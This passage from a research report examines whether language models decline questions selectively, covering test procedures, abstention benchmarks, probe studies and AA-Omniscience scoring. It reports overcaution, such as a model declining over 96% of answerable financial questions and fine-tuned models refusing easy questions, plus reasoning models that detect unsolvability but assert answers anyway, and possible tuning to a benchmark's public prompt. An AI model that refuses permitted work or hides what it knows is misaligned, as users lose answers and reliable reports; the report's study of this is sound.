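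3. Plot errors against coverage. Random declining gives a straight line from zero errors at zero coverage to 500 at full coverage, which passes through 300 at 60% coverage. A model that could identify all its errors would make only 100 there. The selective model makes 140, so it achieves 80% of the possible improvement over chance. A filter based on the original model's confidence is a harder baseline to beat than the random line.

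4. Vary the penalty and examine the questions that the model starts to decline. When λ rises from 1 to 3, the model should give up answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right. If it gives up answers that are right 95% of the time, it has become more timid but not more selective.

5. Change the subject and the format. The tester can use topics absent from training, reword the option to abstain, or remove the correct answer from a multiple-choice question.

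6. Compare declined and answered questions about equally well-known subjects, in case the model is only reacting to unfamiliar names.

The set of declined questions must also be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. A forced-answer accuracy of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 400 declined questions, but about 13 points with 20.

### Forcing current models to answer

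In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the first step to 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts published between January and September 2026. Each question had four options, and models answered three times with "IDK" allowed and three times without it. The last column of the table is an estimate, which assumes that a model does equally well in both settings on the questions it chooses to answer:

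| Model | Forced accuracy, all questions | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions | Forced accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 30% |

Guessing would get 25% right, so four of the models mostly declined questions they knew little about. The exception, GPT-6 Astra, got 98.4% of its answers right, but it answered fewer than 4% of the questions and declined many it could have got right. At λ = 1, answering everything would have earned it 7.6 points per hundred questions, compared with about 3.5 for the answers it gave.

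Astra separates its surest answers from the rest, so its problem is an extremely high threshold for answering rather than a lack of self-knowledge. At λ = 3, its caution would improve its score, but the prompt mentioned no penalty and told the model to abstain only when it had too little information to choose.

The format of a question can also trigger abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems with the options "true" and "false", then added "Unknown". The models chose the new option 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option, the models got about 66% of the problems they had declined right, compared with 50% by chance. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had a similar effect. On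 four-option exam questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

The models got about 79% of all the problems right without the extra option, so the problems they declined were harder than average. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct verdict. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can also mean that the facts do not settle the claim. The models gave this kind of reason for at least 94.6% of their needless abstentions, so many of these may be mistakes in logic rather than expressions of doubt.

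### Questions with no right answer

Forcing a model to answer is informative only when the question has an answer. *AbstentionBench* also tests questions that no model should answer outright, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on the dog's weight, which isn't given. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For some of the mathematics and science questions, it includes both the original and a copy without the necessary context.

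They found that scaling Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention. They based their finding that reasoning training worsens abstention on DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not help it abstain. The reasoning often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not state this in their answers.

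*AbstentionBench* mainly measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. A model that refused every question would score 100%. *AbstentionBench* uses recall because the models it tested rarely declined answerable questions, but this is no longer true of all models.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. The table shows four of the models, with approximate figures for right answers calculated from the published scores:

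| Model | Right, answer present | Declined, answer present | Declined, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across eight models, removing the correct answer from the options raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was small partly because models did not always know the answer, and removing an answer that a model does not recognize should make no difference. But Sol chose the correct answer 58% of the time when it was available, and almost always chose a wrong one when it was removed. Experts did not review the questions, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

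Astra had the highest abstention F1 of the eight models, at 0.618. Under Wilcox and colleagues' formula, a model that declined every question would score 0.667. It would also score 0.50 on their combined accuracy measure, higher than every model except Astra.

A stricter test counts a success only if the model changes its behaviour at the right point. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) supplies evidence in stages and checks whether a model abstains until it has enough, then answers. A model trained only to answer scored zero, while one trained on matched examples with and without enough evidence scored 0.807. *AbstentionBench*'s recall could not show whether a model changes its behaviour at the right point. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), a model trained without examples of supported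 answers avoided answering unsupported questions by abstaining on every question.

### New subjects

Some trained abstention carries over to other subjects. *KARL*'s models improved on three datasets outside their training. *Abstain-R1*, which trained on mathematics problems with missing information, also declined more unanswerable questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian tradition that rarely appears in training text. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, it declined more of the questions it should have declined, but needless refusals also rose modestly.

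Detectors that read a model's internal state transfer less reliably. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trained probes to predict when a model would misread text in an image, then tested them on different datasets. Checking whether the model's repeated answers agreed usually transferred better than the probes. But a probe trained on the most varied dataset reached an average abstention accuracy of 0.675, slightly higher than the agreement check. This suggests that a detector trained on narrow data can learn the features of one dataset rather than general signs of error.

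### Rare names as a shortcut

A model can decline mostly the right questions without estimating its own accuracy. If it is usually wrong about obscure people, refusing questions with unfamiliar names will remove many errors.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention to the name and measuring how much its output changed. A large change meant the error came from a learned association with the name. "Chicago" would be such an error, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. Errors about little-known people usually depended much less on the name.

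The researchers then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions with errors that did not depend on the name, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused:

- 82% of those where its error had not depended on the name
- 28% of those where an association had caused the error
- 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly

When the model had strong associations with a name, it refused to answer about equally often whether its answer would have been right or wrong. Training it instead on errors caused by such associations did not solve the problem, because it then refused in only 33% of new cases where it would have made this kind of error.

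The first fine-tuned model would still do well in a simple forced-answer test. If these rates held across the full question set, it could answer about 14% of the questions it declined and 51% of those it chose to answer. This large gap would appear even though the model has learned little about which of its confident answers are wrong, so the procedure also compares equally well-known subjects.

However, fame is an imperfect measure of familiarity. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the model named something more popular than the correct answer. We can't tell whether this reflects a preference for famous names without knowing how popular the alternatives were. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) controlled for this by asking models to choose between two scientists. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. The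 paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as linking a person to an award or institution.

Models can also claim to recognize invented names. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14% to 20% of the made-up people in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026). A model that abstained only on names it did not recognize would answer questions about these people.

### Internal signals of knowing

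If a model's internal state signals its errors better than its behaviour does, better training might teach the model to use that signal. Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. The probes' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for errors that did not depend on the name, but between 0.58 and 0.69 for association-driven errors. The probes seem to have detected whether the model was recalling something, rather than whether what it recalled was true.

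Other research supports this distinction. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of about 0.99) in a Polish model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The model was still unreliable at answering questions about the famous names. Part of the signal such probes detect may come from spelling. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that letter patterns alone separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for a probe.

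Probes also need to beat simple predictions based on the question and answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models to write conclusions from sets of premises. Ten visible features of the answer, including its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe of the model's internal state reached 0.818. For predictions made before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty did better on new data than every probe.

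Some evidence suggests that a model's internal states carry information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a model's hidden states on the prompt could predict whether its program would work, even after controlling for the prompt's length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that internal states added little information beyond difficulty when comparing different questions, but could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

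That second result suggests waiting until the model has begun to reason. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate the chance of success after every token, and stopped the model when the estimate fell below the reward for abstaining. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model got 43% right when it answered everything. When each method had to abstain on 90% of the problems, 91% of the remaining answers were correct with the probe, compared with 75% with the best alternative.

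It is also hard to decide what counts as knowledge. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studies cases in which a model gave a wrong answer even though the researchers could detect the start of the right one in its intermediate layers. Strengthening that signal usually made the model begin correctly, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Forced-answer accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it measures only what the model can produce, which is also what matters when deciding whether it should answer.

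### A real boundary or a cautious habit

The best evidence that an error penalty can teach a real boundary comes from the MATH models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained at different penalties. Their published figures allow a version of the fourth step. If each more cautious model declined the same problems as the previous one plus some new ones, the unpenalized copy's accuracy on the new ones can be calculated:

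| Increase in λ | Expected accuracy on newly declined problems | Calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50–67% | about 64% |
| 2 to 5 | 67–83% | about 78% |
| 5 to 10 | 83–91% | about 88% |

All three values fall within the range the threshold formula predicts. A general tendency to refuse would not produce this pattern. However, the calculation depends on the declined sets overlapping as assumed.

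The models' explanations for abstaining were less informative. In the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the stated reason was a lack of time or effort in 59% and the difficulty of the problem in 23%. The wording was similar whether abstaining avoided an error or meant missing a problem that a less cautious model often solved, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that a model can identify the problems it would get wrong.

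In other results, abstaining looks more like habit. The models that collapsed into refusal could still answer nearly all the easy questions they declined. The copies of Granite that Jha and colleagues fine-tuned before reinforcement learning on MATH are another example. Judging by the original model's results, about 63% of the answers withheld by the copy taught to decline its own errors would have been right, versus 37% for the copy taught to decline at random, at the same threshold. The first copy had seen about twice as many refusals, which probably made it too cautious. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the models how often to say "I don't know", and that they had to learn when to say it from reinforcement learning.

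The evidence suggests that models learn a real but rough boundary between questions they can and cannot answer in mathematics, where a model can detect that its reasoning is failing. The evidence is weaker for factual recall. TruthRL's models declined most of the questions that nearly every method missed, but that analysis included no answerable questions, and RLEC's control over abstention largely failed on obscure facts. None of the ternary-reward experiments above compared equally well-known subjects, so some of the selectivity they found could be a response to rare names.

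## How released models score when errors cost points

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Public benchmarks that penalize errors give less information about how a model chooses which questions to decline, but they cover the large commercial models that most people use.

### AA-Omniscience and its two measures

The main benchmark of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easier ones. Models answer without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but doesn't give the size of the penalty.

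A language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the benchmark's index is

$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

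This score is the average per hundred questions at λ = 1, with partial answers worth nothing. A model that declines every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, also use a net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones.

The benchmark also has its own hallucination rate, called the AA rate below:

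$$\text{AA rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The AA rate's denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all questions it gets wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranked first for accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, with 57% of the questions right. But its AA rate was 86%, according to *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a blog post that quotes the same leaderboard. The model therefore got 37% of all questions wrong (86% of the 43% it missed) and declined or partly answered only 6%. Subtracting the 37% wrong from the 57% right gives an index of about 20. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about three to two, since the 86% applies only to the questions the model missed.

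A model with a low AA rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an AA rate of only 26%, but it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and 16% right.

The AA rate can rise even when a model makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to 10 of the declined questions, its rate rises to 67%.

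Published figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed similarly. At its launch in June 2026, The Decoder reported an index of 40 and an AA rate of 55%, which imply that the model got about 61% of the questions right and 21% wrong. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an accuracy of 65.4% and an AA rate of 63.6%, which imply 22% wrong. The AA rate rose by almost nine points, although the share of wrong answers rose by less than one. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had updated several benchmarks, including this one, and attributed slightly higher scores to more robust grading. More of the model's answers may have counted as correct under the new grading.

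### Standings in November 2026

In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added new ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score (formerly called the index) of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

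Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score and its AA rate of 11%. The last four columns apply other penalties to the same answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | AA rate | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
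| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice when the penalty for an error is below about half a point, and Carbon is better at any higher penalty. Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated a penalty of 9, although the models that Kalai and colleagues tested did not adjust enough to stated penalties.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest AA rate, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to.

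#### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon had achieved this rate on version 1.1 on November 7. Less than a week earlier, Artificial Analysis' page listed Carbon's rate as 11%. Voss may have used the figure for Argon, which rounds to 4%, or the share of all questions Carbon got wrong, which works out to between 4.3% and 4.8%. In either case, 4.2% would not be comparable with Artificial Analysis' rates for other models.

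The hallucination rates that developers publish can also be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. Such a rate can be compared with the AA rate only if both use the same questions and denominator.

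#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have AA rates that vary just as widely. In June 2026 arrowtsx quoted 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A model with an AA rate of h has a positive index, and so beats a model that refuses every question, only if its accuracy is above h/(1+h). That threshold is about 48% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 22% for GLM-5.2.

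The blog post treats this contrast as evidence against very large models, but two models are too few to establish that. Jackson and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and hallucination among open-weight models, although larger ones knew more.

### Knowledge and abstention since 2025

In November 2025 the best index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. By the time version 1.1 replaced the original questions, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Fable 5.1 at 43. The table shows how several models reached their scores on the original questions. Some of the figures are calculated from the others:

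| Model | Right | Wrong | AA rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |

Anthropic's improvement came from knowledge. Fable 5.1 got almost twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus, but it abstained less often, and the share of questions it declined or partly answered fell from 33% to 9%. The Decoder likewise reported that Claude Opus 5 tends to answer more often when uncertain, with an AA rate of 50%.

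Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 got 1.8 more questions right per hundred than Fable 5, and its AA rate implies that it also got 1.8 more wrong. The index did not change because its fixed penalty made the two increases cancel out. With a penalty of 3, the same change would have lowered the score by 3.6 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro almost entirely by abstaining more. Artificial Analysis measured nearly the same accuracy for both, but the share of questions answered wrong fell by 18 percentage points. If Gemini 3 Pro had avoided that many errors by declining questions at random, it would have lost about 25 points of accuracy instead of one. The newer model must therefore have abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong, unless it also learned enough new facts to replace the right answers it gave up.

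OpenAI's models seem to have gained knowledge and also begun to abstain more. GPT-5.5 knew more than GPT-5 but was slightly more likely to answer wrongly when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest more abstention. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, so Astra probably got no more than about 67% of the original questions right. If so, Astra's index of 44 implies that it answered at most 23% wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5.

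#### What the scores reveal about training

An error penalty in training should produce a fall in errors like Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but fine-tuning on examples of good abstentions or adding a filter that withholds doubtful answers could have the same effect. Neither the benchmark results nor a statement of principles is enough to identify the cause. OpenAI's published guidelines rank abstaining above answering wrongly, but they don't specify a value of λ or establish that any reward used one. TruthRL's rewards are public, but Wei, Yang and colleagues applied them to experimental versions of Llama and Qwen. Attributing a released model's score to a ternary reward would require the developer's account of that model's rewards, and ideally a comparison with a copy trained without the penalty.

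### Limits of a single public score

A fixed penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is too low for a clinic and too high for a quiz. Jackson and colleagues worry that the penalty is too harsh, because a model that refused every question would have ranked so well. They suggest that a future version could use 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 33% and reward more guessing. Publishing the shares of right and wrong answers would be more useful, since readers could then apply a penalty that suits their own case.

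Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the AA rate a weight of 5%, and doesn't use the net score. Oddly, a model with Fable 5.1's results would score slightly lower if it replaced an abstention with a right answer. Doing so on one question per hundred would gain it 0.10 points for accuracy and lose it about 0.11 through its higher AA rate. Replacing an error with an abstention would gain it about 0.16 points, slightly more than replacing the error with a right answer.

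The questions also cover a narrow kind of use. They are in English, have one short answer and must be answered without searching, whereas many products let a model look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model still needs its own knowledge to search well, for instance to recognize an acronym. But a model that guesses from memory on this test might search if it could, and a model that declines might stop searching too early. A long answer can also mix correct and invented claims, which a single grade would not distinguish.

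A model's willingness to answer can differ greatly between tests. To score 44 on the AA-Omniscience index, GPT-6 Astra must have answered at least 44% of the questions, but it answered fewer than 4% of the recent financial questions in *FinCutBench*. The tests differ in subject and format, so neither figure shows how cautious the model is in general.

Some scores also come from more than one model. Anthropic's service passes certain requests to another model for safety reasons, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions sent to Fable 5.

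Finally, a developer could tune a model to the benchmark by training on the public questions. To limit this, Artificial Analysis keeps most of the benchmark's questions private and replaced the public set in version 1.1. When that version launched, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This confirms that the two sets are similarly difficult, but it doesn't test for tuning, because the new public questions had only just appeared. A larger gap among later models would be a warning sign.

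A developer can still train a model to abstain more often on this style of question when the questions themselves are private. The prompt is public, and a model could learn to respond to its wording without learning which answers are doubtful. Rewording the prompt and forcing the model to answer, as in the test procedure above, would help reveal this.
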